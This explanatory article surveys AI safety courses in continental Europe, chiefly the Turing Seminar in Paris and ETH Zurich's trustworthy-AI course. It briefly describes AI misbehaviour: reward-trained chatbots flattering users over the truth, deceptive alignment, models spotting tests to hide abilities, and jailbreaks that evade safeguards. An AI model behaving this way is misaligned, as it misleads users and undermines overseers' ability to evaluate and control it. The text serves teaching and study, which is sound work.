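# AI safety and alignment courses at continental European universities

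## What counts as a university course in AI safety

AI safety is the study of how to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, whether by accident, through misuse or because people lose control of them. The field took shape in the mid-2000s around the worry that a future machine with human-level or greater abilities might escape human control, and it has since expanded to include systems already in use. Since about 2022, universities in France, Switzerland, Germany and several other continental European countries have offered courses on it for credit. Some of these courses teach how people might lose control of very capable AI, others how to prove theorems about image classifiers, and others what the EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation, requires of companies. It is often hard to tell from a course's title which of these it covers.

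### Safety and its neighbours

Much recent work on safety concerns general-purpose AI, meaning models that can do many different tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. A class on AI safety might cover how far a developer can trust a test if the model can detect that it is being tested. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that models now more often distinguish test settings from real use, so dangerous abilities could go unnoticed before release. The report also defines loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it.

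Alignment is the part of AI safety concerned with making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. A typical question in class would be whether a chatbot that people reward for pleasing answers learns to be accurate or only agreeable. Alignment does not guarantee safety, since a model that helps a user build a weapon is aligned with that user.

Trustworthy AI is a European umbrella term for AI that is robust, private, fair, transparent and lawful. The AI Act includes the promotion of trustworthy AI among the aims in its opening recital (Council of the EU, 2024, German text). A class might cover robustness certification, such as proving that a network reading chest X-rays gives the same diagnosis for every image within a stated distance of the original. The subject overlaps with AI safety, but a teacher can spend a whole semester on it without mentioning alignment.

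AI ethics deals with values, norms and effects on society, including the question of whether an employer should let even an accurate model rank job applicants. In *Beyond Prompting*, Tan, Kamioka and Nguyen (2026) describe a safety course they built in Japan. They distinguish ethics from safety education, by which they mean learning to recognise how systems fail, plan tests for those failures and propose remedies.

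AI security is the protection of AI systems against deliberate attack. A researcher might study how many doctored images an attacker must add to the training data before a classifier stops recognising stop signs. In *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025) distinguish security from safety by intent, with safety covering unintended harm. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption, but an attacker can alter the message and compute a new checksum to match. To guard against that, the sender needs a code that depends on a secret key.

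Bengio and colleagues draw the line differently, counting malicious misuse under safety and keeping "security" for technical interference, such as a cyberattack or a leak of a model's source code. A lesson on stopping a chatbot from helping someone make a pathogen is therefore a safety lesson under their definition, but a security lesson under the narrower one if the user has to trick the model. The wider definition suits university courses better, because a teacher who covers the risks of language models can hardly leave out misuse.

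In the AI Act, "systemic risk" means large-scale risk from the most capable general-purpose models, whose providers have extra duties. Bengio and colleagues use the same term for risks that arise from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society. "AI literacy" in the Act means the skills and knowledge that people need to use or provide AI systems in an informed way.

### Credits, electives and formats

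Continental universities measure study in European Credit Transfer and Accumulation System (ECTS) credits. The Bologna Follow-Up Group, which steers Europe's common degree structure, sets a full-time year at 60 credits in its *ECTS Users' Guide* (2015). According to the *ECTS Guideline*, a summary from PHDL, a teacher-training college in Linz, a year is usually 1,500 to 1,800 hours of work, so a credit is 25 to 30 hours. Those hours include lectures, projects, private study and exams, so the number of credits says little about teaching time. A five-credit course means 125 to 150 hours of work, of which the student may spend a third or less in a classroom.

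A bachelor's degree commonly takes 180 credits and a master's 60 to 120, as in the University of Groningen's list of Dutch AI programmes. A master's usually consists of compulsory courses, a thesis and electives, which students pick from a catalogue. A department can add an elective without redesigning the degree, so electives are the easiest way to introduce a new subject. Because electives are optional, a course can exist for years while most students on the degree never take it.

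What students do depends largely on the course format. In a lecture course, a teacher presents the material weekly, often with exercise classes, and a final exam decides the grade. In a seminar, students do most of the presenting. Each student explains one or more research papers to the group, leads the discussion and often writes a report. A block seminar fits the same work into a few long days, often at the end of the semester. In a project lab, teams build or test something and hand in code and a write-up.

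A course taught over fewer days can still be full-length. Tan and colleagues taught theirs in seven weekly blocks of three and a half hours, which their university treated as equal to a 14-week semester. The course combined lectures, guest speakers and group discussion, but included no programming. Attendance counted for 20% of the grade, a midterm presentation for 30%, and a final talk and report for the remaining 50%.

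Seminars and block seminars matter for a young subject because departments can offer them more easily than lecture courses. A seminar leader can work from a good reading list, without the settled body of material a lecturer needs. Block seminars also suit teachers with jobs elsewhere, who can come for three days more easily than once a week for fourteen weeks.

To get a course into the catalogue, an outsider usually needs the backing of a professor or programme director. That person either takes formal responsibility for the course while the outsider teaches it, or has the university hire the outsider by the course, on a contract called a *Lehrauftrag* in German and a *vacation* in French. The department then decides the credits, the form of assessment and which degrees the course counts towards. CeSIA (the French Center for AI Safety), a Paris nonprofit founded in March 2024, teaches accredited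 courses as an outsider at two of France's *écoles normales supérieures*. It files them under "academic field-building", meaning work to bring more people and institutions into AI safety. Such courses may end if the sponsoring professor leaves or the contract lapses.

Strictly, agencies and ministries accredit institutions or whole degree programmes, not individual courses. But people call a course accredited if a university lists it and it counts towards a degree, whoever teaches it.

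### A test with three conditions

Three conditions separate a university course in AI safety from its neighbours:

- it carries credit towards a degree;
- safety is its main subject;
- it covers harms from general-purpose models.

To count, a course must carry credit and have AI safety as its main subject. A course without credit may be excellent, but no university has endorsed it, no examiner has to pass or fail anyone, and students must fit it around the work that does earn credit. Without the subject requirement, nearly every machine-learning degree would qualify because of a lecture or two. A workable threshold is that at least half the sessions cover safety. This excludes a deep-learning course with one week on attacks but includes a course that spends its first month on how language models work and the rest on how they fail. Tan and colleagues found that safety courses commonly begin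 with such a grounding.

A course can count as a safety course without covering general-purpose models. Researchers disagree about what safety mostly consists of, and requiring this coverage would settle the disagreement by definition and exclude courses such as ETH Zurich's Reliable and Trustworthy AI, which approaches safety through robustness and privacy. The condition is still worth applying because it separates one kind of safety course from another. A student worried about loss of control who takes a semester-long course on certified image classifiers will learn some useful mathematics, but perhaps nothing about loss of control. The Turing Seminar in Paris, which covers the risks of general-purpose AI, meets all three conditions.

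Some courses clearly fail one of the conditions. AI Safety Gothenburg's *AI Safety Courses* offered one course on alignment and one on governance, with readings chosen by experts, weekly discussions, an optional research project and a certificate at the end. The subject fits, but a certificate from a local group is not credit. These were student-run courses, the usual name for reading and discussion programmes that a student group or nonprofit organises outside any degree. Most of the AI programmes on the Groningen list include at least one course on ethics and society. Those courses carry credit, but their subject is ethics, not AI safety.

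Short courses are harder to classify. The Bologna Follow-Up Group's *ECTS Users' Guide* (2025), a draft revision of the 2015 handbook, covers stand-alone courses that lead to "micro-credentials", small certificates for people who do not want a full qualification. A week-long safety school could therefore award ECTS credits that do not count towards any degree. Such a school meets the credit condition only if a student's home university accepts the credits, which may vary between students.

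Whether a course meets the main-subject condition also depends on how broadly "safety" is defined. Stanford's list of its own courses on safe, robust and trustworthy AI ranges from law and policy to Navigation for Autonomous Systems, Advanced Feedback Control Design, and State Estimation and Filtering. Although engineers have good reason to call control theory a safety subject, since it keeps aircraft in the air, a course on filtering teaches a general tool. Counting every course of that kind would include a large part of what any engineering faculty teaches.

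The title of *Sécurité de l'IA*, a 2024–25 course at the Rennes campus of the engineering school CentraleSupélec, can be translated as "AI safety", but the school described the course as an introduction to the use of AI in cybersecurity and to attacks on AI-based methods. Its examples of systems that might be attacked were those that detect network intruders or analyse malicious software. The course took 35 hours of student work, or a little over one ECTS credit, including 15 contact hours. Nine of the contact hours were lectures, with three each on neural networks and how they learn, attacks against them, and defences. In the other six hours, students first built an image classifier and then, in a second practical that determined the grade, attacked and defended one.

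The course counts towards a degree, so it meets the credit condition. It does not deal with general-purpose models. Whether safety is its main subject is not clear-cut, because attacks on classifiers are also standard material in courses on robustness, and Lin and colleagues note that some researchers consider resistance to such attacks part of AI safety. It is best classed as a short security course, because its purpose is to teach students to protect a detection system from an adversary, and it hardly covers the harm that an AI system might do to people.

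### Why course titles mislead

The problem with that title also arises at other schools, because English distinguishes "safety" from "security", French has two words that divide the meanings differently, and German has one word for both.

According to a CeSIA footnote, "safety" is usually translated as *sécurité* and "security" as *sûreté*. Aviation follows this rule, and the Office québécois de la langue française gives "aviation safety" as the English equivalent of *sécurité aérienne*. Industry does too. In FranceTerme, *sûreté industrielle* (2013) is the official French term for "industrial security", which mainly concerns malicious acts. Nuclear engineers use the two words the other way round. In the IAEA's *Glossaire de la sûreté et de la sécurité nucléaires de l'AIEA*, *sûreté* is safety and *sécurité* is security. According to *Sûreté et sécurité nucléaire* (2024), a fact sheet from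 the French nuclear association GAENA, the two words have the same meaning etymologically, and usage varies between organisations.

French texts on AI also use *sûreté* and *sécurité* inconsistently. The French summary of the 2024 interim international report was titled *Rapport scientifique international sur la sécurité de l'IA avancée*. The full report, which appeared in French in January 2025 as *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (Bengio, 2025), has *sûreté* in its title but *sécurité* in the header of the same page. Enssib, a French library school, has a catalogue entry for part of the EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* in which the "Safety and Security" chapter is translated as *la sûreté et la sécurité*, the reverse of CeSIA's rule. In *Recommandations de sécurité pour un système d'IA générative*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, *sécurité* means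 cybersecurity. *Sécurité de l'IA* is thus both the name of CeSIA's field and the title of the course in Rennes, although the two have little to do with each other.

German uses one word, *Sicherheit*, for both safety and security. acatech's *Sicherheit*, a primer from the German academy of engineering, explains the difference with a head of government's car, in which the airbags are for safety and the bulletproof glass is for security. Germans can say *Betriebssicherheit* (operational safety) to be more exact, but the word is used for machines and buildings. Bitkom's *Leitfaden KI & Informationssicherheit* (2025), a guide from the German digital industry's association, puts the basics of *KI-Sicherheit* under information security, in the same chapter as a section on attacks. But *Sicherheit* means safety in the German text of the AI Act, where it appears alongside health as something to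 protect.

Searching course catalogues by title therefore returns security courses that have nothing to do with alignment or loss of control, and misses safety courses whose titles contain none of the expected words, such as the Turing Seminar. Searching in English helps only in part, because "trustworthy", "reliable" and "responsible" each cover several kinds of course. Only the syllabus shows whether a course covers AI safety, and some departments publish no more than a paragraph.

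### No census

There is no known full census of AI safety courses at continental European universities. Tan and colleagues scanned courses worldwide, but they called the result illustrative rather than exhaustive, and their table includes no course from continental Europe. Data on AI teaching in general is also limited. The education chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* describes it as "fragmented and lagging" and relies on computer science figures as a substitute.

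The few existing lists were made for other purposes. A volunteer compiles the *List of AI safety courses and resources* and asks readers to send in missing entries. CeSIA lists groups that have taught from its textbook, the AI Safety Atlas. Most are student groups and nonprofits, but the list also includes the course at the two *écoles normales*. Such lists are more likely to include courses whose teachers already know the compilers. A professor in Graz or Bologna who runs a good seminar on the subject but has never met anyone who works in AI safety field-building could easily be missing from all of them.

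Any count of these courses is therefore a minimum and needs to state the definition it uses. A rise from one year to the next may only reflect better searching, and a country with no known course may well have one. Claims that a course is the first or only one deserve the same caution. CeSIA describes its course as the only accredited one in France on the safety of general-purpose AI and as the first in continental Europe since 2022, though it reasonably puts a question mark after the second claim. In the summary of the same announcement, CeSIA omits "general-purpose" and refers to the only accredited AI safety courses in France. That claim is much broader, and supporting it would require checking the robustness and trustworthy-AI courses at every French university and engineering school.

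## The Turing Seminar in Paris: a course on the risks of general-purpose AI

The Turing Seminar is an elective on the risks of general-purpose AI and what researchers can do about them. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, now director of CeSIA, created it for ENS Ulm and ENS Paris-Saclay, two of the small, selective *écoles normales supérieures* that train many of France's researchers. At ENS Paris-Saclay, the seminar is part of the MVA (*Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage*), the second year of a research master's in the mathematics of machine learning and images. The degree dates from 1996 and has 180 places, according to Université Paris-Saclay's *M2 Mathematics, Vision, Learning*. Applicants come from mathematics, computer science, physics or an engineering school, so a lecturer can assume they know linear algebra and probability, but not that they know AI safety.

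### How it began and where it stands

The seminar started as a project of EffiSciences, a French nonprofit where Segerie then led the work on AI. In a June 2023 review of the group's first year of AI safety work, Dana, Segerie and Berthet counted three courses, in the MVA, at ENS Paris-Saclay and at ENS Ulm, with 40 students in all. Segerie was the main teacher and made about 1,001 slides. Two of the students were due to teach the course the following year. The review advises groups elsewhere that a couple of emails could be enough to find out whether a course is possible. CeSIA launched in 2024 and then took over the seminar.

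Université Paris-Saclay's official 2026–27 catalogue lists the seminar under the *M2 Mathématiques, Vision, Apprentissage* (MVA) as *Séminaire Turing - Sûreté et interprétabilité des IA à usage général* ("safety and interpretability of general-purpose AI"). The course carries 2.5 ECTS credits, half as many as most MVA courses, for 12 hours of lectures in French in the first semester. That implies at least 50 hours of work outside class. The catalogue labels it an "Opening" module, like the degree's short courses on AI regulation and on AI and the environment.

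Whether the seminar ran in 2025–26 is less clear. Segerie's personal page still listed it among his courses in March 2026, but in October 2025 CeSIA's list of courses showed two completed runs at the two schools and none in progress. The 2023 course finished in mid-November, so a run on the same calendar would have been under way in October. Either the list was out of date or the seminar did not run at its usual time that autumn. The 2026–27 entry covers only the MVA, so it does not show whether ENS Ulm still offers the course.

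### The syllabus in order

The first version of the seminar had ten two-hour sessions. Segerie adapted it from AGI Safety Fundamentals, an online programme based on reading and small-group discussion. The researcher Richard Ngo compiled that programme's curriculum to introduce the alignment problem and the main lines of research on it. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. The seminar was taught through lectures, with exercises at the end of each part and, in some sessions, a ten-minute student discussion.

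The course opened with the state of AI capabilities. Someone who thinks language models only finish sentences will not see why a model that writes and runs its own code could be worrying. The course then covered threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a system could end up causing harm. *AI Safety Atlas* (Grey, Segerie and colleagues, 2024), the textbook that grew out of the course, sorts the risks into misuse by people, misalignment, and "systemic" risks that arise when AI interacts with other complex systems. This use of "systemic" is closer to the international report's than to the AI Act's.

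A threat model needs a mechanism, and reward learning from human feedback supplies one that students can work through on paper. Developers cannot write down a formula for a good answer, so they ask people to compare answers. A rater sees two replies to the same question and picks the better one. From many such choices the developer trains a second model, the reward model, which gives every reply a score *r*. The usual assumption is that the chance of a rater preferring reply A to reply B depends only on the difference between their scores:

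P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

The developer then trains the chatbot to produce high-scoring replies, with a penalty of strength β for drifting too far from the way it wrote before.

Suppose a user shows the chatbot a faulty proof. Reply A praises the proof, and reply B points out that the third line divides by zero. If seven raters in ten prefer the praise, the reward model learns a score difference of ln(7/3), or about 0.85, in favour of the wrong answer. Training can then magnify the bias. If the chatbot can give only these two replies and starts out equally likely to give either, its odds of giving praise after training to the optimum are (7/3)^(1/β) to one. With β at 1, it praises the bad proof 70% of the time, which matches the share of raters who preferred praise. With β at 0.2, a weaker penalty, it does so almost 99% of the time. The training works as intended in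 this example, but it closely follows preferences that were a poor guide to the truth.

Goal misgeneralisation can occur even when the reward is right. In a standard example, researchers trained an agent to play CoinRun, a simple platform game, on levels where the coin was always at the far right. They rewarded the agent for reaching the coin, as they intended. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, still jumping over obstacles on the way. "Get the coin" and "go right" had earned the same reward on every training level, so the agent had no basis for learning one rather than the other.

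This differs from overfitting, in which a model does well on its training data and badly on anything new. The CoinRun agent played new levels competently but went to the wrong place. Grey and colleagues therefore treat the generalisation of capabilities and of goals separately. They then discuss deceptive alignment, in which a model with unintended goals behaves well during training because doing so helps it keep those goals. This claim goes far beyond what CoinRun can support, and a student has good reason to ask for separate evidence.

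The last part of the first version covered interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, first in vision models and then in transformers, the type of network behind chatbots. Vision is a convenient place to start because students can look at the images that make a given neuron respond most strongly. Language models require other tools, such as the logit lens. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers and converts only the last layer's output into probabilities for the next word. The logit lens applies the same conversion to earlier layers. Given "The capital of France is", a student may find that "Paris" becomes the most probable next word well before the final layer.

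Dana and colleagues concluded from the first year that subjects such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network from its parts, are scientifically mature enough to teach. Their evidence is that two demanding schools accepted the course and students followed it. This is good evidence that the material can fill a syllabus, though universities also teach many subjects with unsettled methods.

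The seminar's lecture time has fallen from 20 hours to 14 in the later version on CeSIA's list, and then to 12 in the 2026–27 catalogue. The 14-hour version had seven two-hour sessions and a project. Interpretability still seems to be part of the course, since it is now in the title.

### The November 2023 hackathon

The autumn 2023 course ended with a hackathon on 11 and 12 November, at which 44 participants submitted 28 projects. EffiSciences published a selection with comments. Most students worked alone or in pairs and could evidently choose almost any topic. They reviewed the arguments over releasing model weights, summarised DeepMind's alignment plan, criticised the computer scientist Yann LeCun's proposed AI architecture and surveyed safety benchmarks. One team wrote a short story about a deceptive AI, and one student summarised the difficulties of regulating foundation models under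 the AI Act. Only a handful of the projects involved data or code.

A weekend project is a better test of whether students can read a debate and take a position on it than of their technical skill, because it leaves little time for technical work. EffiSciences published remarks on the projects but no marks or grading scheme. The current catalogue describes the seminar's assessment as partly continuous, but it uses the same phrase for an MVA course in which a final exam counts for 90%, so it is unclear how much of the seminar's grade is continuous.

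The strongest technical project came from David Heurtel-Depeiges, who looked for understandable units inside a vision network. Individual neurons make poor units, because a single neuron may respond to things as unrelated as cats' faces and the fronts of cars. One explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over several of them. Dictionary learning tries to undo the mixing. It takes the list of activations *x* that an image produces and rewrites it as a sum of directions from a large "dictionary":

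x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

For any one image, nearly all the weights *f* should be zero. An algorithm searches for directions *d* that keep both the error in rebuilding *x* and the total size of the weights small. Researchers call each direction a feature and hope it will correspond to one recognisable thing.

Researchers at Anthropic had recently applied the method to a small language model, and Heurtel-Depeiges adapted it to images. He examined 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and found that 46 of the features but only 2 of the neurons were interpretable and responded to a single kind of thing. The difference is too large to be due to chance.

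The count also depends on a person's judgement of what a set of pictures have in common. One label described a feature as responding to pointy, metallic objects. A reader who commented on the post thought it responded to such objects in tightly packed rows, and predicted that the throne of swords from *Game of Thrones* would activate it. The same reader proposed a better test, in which a model that can process images is given the verbal description and picks the photographs that fit it from a random set. Comparing its choices with the feature's actual responses would produce a score for each label, whereas the project had only a judgement by eye.

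Another team of students, Gabriel Ben Zenou and Joachim Collin, defended interpretability against their teacher, Segerie, who had published an essay disputing nearly every argument that it will make AI safer. He replied in the margins of their document. The seminar taught interpretability at length despite his doubts about how much it would help.

### From slides to textbook

By June 2023 the organisers were turning their material into a textbook so that groups at other universities could run similar courses. Markov Grey and Segerie wrote the textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, with Jeanne Salle and Charles Martinet. It is in English, so it can reach a much wider audience than the lectures, which CeSIA has put on YouTube in French.

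It has nine chapters, and the early ones follow the order of the seminar. The first sets out the evidence that models become steadily more capable as their size, training data and computing power increase. The second divides the risks into misuse, misalignment and systemic risk, and the third surveys strategies against each. A chapter on governance covers control over chips and data, companies' internal safety rules, national regulation and international agreements. The seminar's first version, as Dana and colleagues outline it, was more technical than this, although several of the 2023 projects dealt with regulation.

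The remaining chapters are mainly technical, beginning with evaluations. Grey and colleagues distinguish tests of what a model can do, such as helping to make a weapon, from tests of what it tends to do when nobody has asked for harm. They also describe control evaluations, a third kind, which check whether safeguards would hold even if the model worked against them. The specification chapter covers human feedback and its failures, and the generalisation chapter covers problems like the one in CoinRun.

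The eighth chapter covers scalable oversight, which follows from the faulty-proof example. Raters can check a short proof if they take the trouble, but no rater can reliably say which of two versions of a million-line program is safer, so their feedback carries little information. One proposal is to break the task into pieces small enough for people to judge. In another, debate, two models argue opposite sides and a person decides which made the better case. The final chapter is on interpretability, as in the seminar.

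When CeSIA announced the launch of the Atlas, it named Ryan Kidd as the book's main funder through Manifund, a platform that lets selected individuals pass on donors' money as grants. The Atlas's front page credits Open Philanthropy, a large American grant-making foundation. Both could be right if the foundation's support came later, but neither source gives amounts or dates, or mentions money from the two schools.

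The book has spread more widely than the course. CeSIA's list of where it has been used includes a reading group in Vancouver and one round of an international online programme with 236 participants in more than 30 countries.

### Whether it was the first

The organisers' claim to have been first has changed over the years. In June 2023 Dana and colleagues wrote that they were the only people to have taught academic courses on these topics in France. CeSIA's later announcement, with its question mark over continental Europe, also has a footnote reading "and in the European Union?" By February 2026 the claim appeared without a question mark in a speaker biography in ai-phi's *Are We Losing Control?* (2026), the notice for a talk in Paris. The biography describes Segerie's course as the first university-accredited one in the EU on the safety of general-purpose AI.

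The change of region matters because Switzerland is in continental Europe but not in the EU. A course at ETH Zurich could therefore count against the claim about continental Europe but not the claim about the EU. ETH's Reliable and Trustworthy AI is a rival under the continental European claim only if that claim covers AI safety in general, rather than just general-purpose models.

In France, the most similar courses are in the same catalogue. Université Paris-Saclay lists Responsible Machine Learning, a 2.5-credit course on fairness, accountability, transparency and human agency, and Regulating AI, whose fourth and last session covers foundation models. Neither is mainly about the safety of general-purpose AI, though Responsible Machine Learning comes close, since Segerie has helped assess its students' technical AI safety projects. The security course in Rennes covers a different subject.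 No course found so far contradicts the claim about France, as long as the claim is limited to general-purpose AI.

The best-documented early course elsewhere in the EU is the University of Tartu's *Special Course in Machine Learning* (2023) in Estonia. It was about the risks of misaligned AI and followed a public online alignment course by Ngo and three other researchers. Students did a project and handed in about a page of a research journal each week. The course was in its fourteenth week in December 2023. The Paris seminar had finished its first courses by June 2023, so it came first unless Tartu had taught an earlier edition.

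Tartu still casts doubt on the wider claim, because it shows how little a department needed to start a course once a good curriculum was online. Ngo's was available before the Paris seminar began, and a lecturer anywhere in the EU could have built a small elective on it without telling anyone in the field. The EU claim is plausible and nobody has refuted it, but there is no census of courses to check it against, so the question mark should have stayed.

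### The objection to "general intelligence"

Some academics think the premise of such a course is mistaken. Lucile Sassatelli, a professor of computer science, presents artificial general intelligence as a *fantasme* (fantasy) in *Grands défis sociétaux*, her course for first-year students at Université Côte d'Azur. The course, which ran in autumn 2025, also covers how language models work and how AI affects jobs, the environment and study. It takes 10 to 12 hours of private study and ends in a multiple-choice test.

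She regards the step from narrow to general AI as an act of faith, arguing that success at separate tasks does not guarantee progress towards a machine that equals people at everything. She quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who compared the idea to building a ladder to the Moon. She also cites the French psychologist Olivier Houdé, who sees intelligence as above all the ability to suppress a quick wrong answer and switch to slower reasoning. Doubt, anticipated regret and fear of error help people do this, but a computer has no body to protect and no aims of its own.

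In the sharpest part of the argument, Sassatelli follows Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who trace the pursuit of artificial general intelligence back to Anglo-American eugenics through transhumanism and related movements. One of these is effective altruism, which tries to work out how to do the most good. On this account, talk of extinction directs the attention of the public and politicians to imaginary problems and away from harm that AI already does, often to the same groups that eugenicists targeted. This criticism is relevant to the seminar because the programme that Segerie adapted came out of an effective altruism group in Cambridge.

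The argument about narrow AI is the weakest of these. Sassatelli describes real systems as separate functions, one for each task. Yet one of her own examples is a language model that follows a written instruction to classify a film review, and another row of the same table gives that task to a dedicated classifier. The same language model could also translate the review or write a new one. General-purpose systems are in wide use, whatever one thinks of the word "intelligence". Houdé's account may well be right about people, but that does not mean a machine must work the same way to do the same things. A chatbot that flatters its users misleads them whether or not it has feelings.

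The historical argument is harder to assess. Where an idea came from can explain why rich people fund it, but not whether a technical claim is true, such as the claim that a reward model favours flattery. The claim about distraction could be tested, but Sassatelli's slides offer no measurement. In a loosely relevant project from the 2023 hackathon, Gurvan Richardeau and Raphaël Pesah found about 57,000 articles on AGI from 2023, against 18,000 on AI safety. By their automated analysis, about 71% of the articles that discussed AGI treated it as a good thing and 23% as a cause for worry. If these figures are roughly right, the coverage was far more enthusiastic than fearful, but they don't show whether the fear crowded out reporting on present harms.

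When presenting AI risks, CeSIA generally shows failures that someone has demonstrated and avoids theoretical arguments such as the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a system of any level of intelligence could have almost any goal. Its own benchmark of safeguards is an example that can worry people whether or not they believe in general intelligence. The safeguards are meant to detect jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. Every safeguard CeSIA tested did badly on at least one dataset, with detection rates falling below 34.2%.

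The reply works for much of the seminar, including the material on human feedback, CoinRun and features in vision networks. But CeSIA was describing how it presents risks in general, and the Atlas textbook also contains a good deal of theory and forecasting: definitions of general intelligence and superintelligence, expert opinion on when transformative AI might arrive, and scenarios for how fast it would then advance. Sassatelli's objection still has force against this material, although the Atlas measures capability and generality on continuous scales, with no single threshold for a machine to cross. A fair version of the course would include her reading list alongside those chapters. The catalogue entry avoids the disputed term by using "general-purpose AI", but the course is still titled "An introduction to AGI Safety" on Segerie's own page.

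## ETH Zurich: safety as robustness, privacy and testing

Reliable and Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence is a graduate course at ETH Zurich, run by Martin Vechev's Secure, Reliable, and Intelligent Systems (SRI) Lab. It covers attacks on machine-learning models and methods for proving or testing that a model withstands them. Students start from a trained network and an exact description of what an attacker may change, then work out the worst result those changes could cause, whereas the Turing Seminar in Paris starts from the ways AI could cause serious harm.

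### From interpretability to language models

The course is several years older than the Paris seminar. It first ran in autumn 2017 as Reliable and Interpretable Artificial Intelligence, according to *Current Courses*, the ETH Zurich lab's own list. By then, Vechev's group had spent years teaching program analysis, the practice of proving facts about software without running it on every possible input. Certification applies the same idea to neural networks. The course therefore grew out of software engineering and drew little on the worries about superhuman AI behind the Paris syllabus.

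In 2020, the last year the course had its old name, ETH Zurich described the subject as research underlying "safe, trustworthy, and reliable AI". Students still learned probabilistic programming (a way of writing statistical models as code) and methods for interpreting networks. ETH Zurich (2021) dropped both topics, introduced the present title, and added lectures on fairness and on attacks against shared training. It also removed the word "safe" from the description. Eight of that year's lectures were recordings from 2020, so the course changed less than the new title implies. ETH Zurich (2022) arranged the material under robustness, privacy and fairness. The 2023 course added a fourth part on foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind chatbots.

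The autumn 2025 edition had 13 weekly lectures, from 17 September to 10 December. Each week the teaching staff published an exercise sheet with solutions and discussed some of them in an optional session. The exam resembles the exercises, so a student who only watches the recordings will probably struggle. Students also build a system in a group coding project, which requires Python and PyTorch, a standard neural network library. In earlier years the staff handed out networks and test cases for the project, which suggests that students wrote programs to certify the networks. The course assumes linear algebra, analysis, probability and some machine learning, so its entry requirements are close to those of the MVA in Paris.

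Sorting the lectures by their titles shows how much the programme changed in 2025.

| Main subject of the lecture | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks, certification and robust training | 6 | 6 | 5 |
| Privacy, apart from language models | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Fairness | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Regulation and synthetic data | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Language models | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Introduction, project briefing or guest lecture | 2 | 1 | 2 |

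In 2023 the ETH Zurich course covered language models only in its last lecture, on 20 December. The 2024 course had the same four parts and also ended with one lecture on language models, but without an exercise sheet. For 2025 ETH Zurich replaced the parts on fairness and foundation models with one called "Provenance and Evaluation in Generative AI", and moved attacks on language models into the parts on robustness and privacy. The four new lectures cover attacks and defences, privacy together with the security of AI agents, watermarks, and benchmarking.

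ETH gives no reason for dropping fairness. The obvious explanation is a lack of time, since the lectures on fairness and regulation took up three weeks and the lectures on language models needed three more. The course kept almost all of its material on certification. Even if time was short, it is odd that a course with "trustworthy" in its title no longer teaches fairness, which most European definitions of trustworthy AI include.

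The change also affects how the course should be classified, because it hardly dealt with harms from general-purpose models up to 2024 but did so in about a third of its lectures in 2025. None of the lecture titles mentions alignment or loss of control. It is unclear whether the course ran again in autumn 2026 and, if so, whether the programme changed further.

### Proving a property of a small network

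Certification is still the largest single subject. Real networks have millions of units, but one with two inputs and two hidden units is enough to show the method. Let the inputs be x₁ = 0.5 and x₂ = 0.2, perhaps the brightness of two pixels, and let an attacker move each of them by up to 0.1 in either direction. ReLU, the most common building block of such networks, leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. The network computes:

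h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

output = h₁ + h₂

Without interference, h₁ is 0.3, h₂ is 0.7 and the output is 1.0. Suppose the network accepts an image when the output exceeds 0.7. The property to prove is that the output exceeds 0.7 for every input the attacker can reach.

A certificate has to cover every input in the range, and there are infinitely many. An attack on the network tries many inputs and keeps the lowest output. It would never get below 0.8, but a failed attack does not show that a better one would also fail.

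The way to do that with the least computation is to track an interval for each quantity, which the ETH lectures call the "box" method. The attacker can set x₁ anywhere from 0.4 to 0.6 and x₂ anywhere from 0.1 to 0.3. The difference x₁ − x₂ then lies between 0.1 and 0.5, and the sum x₁ + x₂ between 0.5 and 0.9. Both intervals are positive, so ReLU leaves them unchanged. Adding them gives an output between 0.6 and 1.4. The lower bound of 0.6 is below 0.7, so the proof fails.

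The network is fine, however, and the failure comes from the method. An output of 0.6 would require h₁ and h₂ to be at their lowest at the same time, but h₁ is lowest when x₂ = 0.3 and h₂ is lowest when x₂ = 0.1. The box method includes this impossible combination because it ignores that the two hidden units share their inputs.

DeepPoly keeps that information. Vechev and three colleagues, Gagandeep Singh, Timon Gehr and Markus Püschel, presented it in a paper that is still on the course's reading list. For each unit it stores linear expressions that bound the unit from below and above in terms of the previous layer, and it substitutes them backwards until only the inputs remain. In this example the expressions are exact:

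output = (x₁ − x₂) + (x₁ + x₂) = 2x₁

The x₂ terms cancel. With x₁ between 0.4 and 0.6, the output lies between 0.8 and 1.2. This is always above 0.7, so the property holds for every allowed input.

The example was easy because ReLU never had to switch anything off. If the attacker may move each input by 0.2, x₁ ranges from 0.3 to 0.7 and x₂ from 0 to 0.4, so x₁ − x₂ can be anything from −0.1 to 0.7. The unit h₁ is then zero for some inputs and positive for others, and no single linear expression describes it. DeepPoly encloses the bent line of the ReLU between two straight ones. Writing z for x₁ − x₂, the upper line runs from zero at z = −0.1 to 0.7 at z = 0.7:

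h₁ ≤ 0.875z + 0.0875

Substituting this into the output gives an upper bound of 1.45, but the true maximum is 1.4. DeepPoly would therefore fail to prove that the output stays below 1.42, even though it does.

Branch and bound deals with this by splitting the problem into two branches. In the first, x₁ is at least as large as x₂, so h₁ equals x₁ − x₂ and the output is 2x₁, which cannot exceed 1.4. In the second, x₁ is smaller than x₂, so h₁ is zero and the output is x₁ + x₂, which even the crude box bound limits to 1.1. The two branches cover every input, and the output stays below 1.42 in both, so the property holds.

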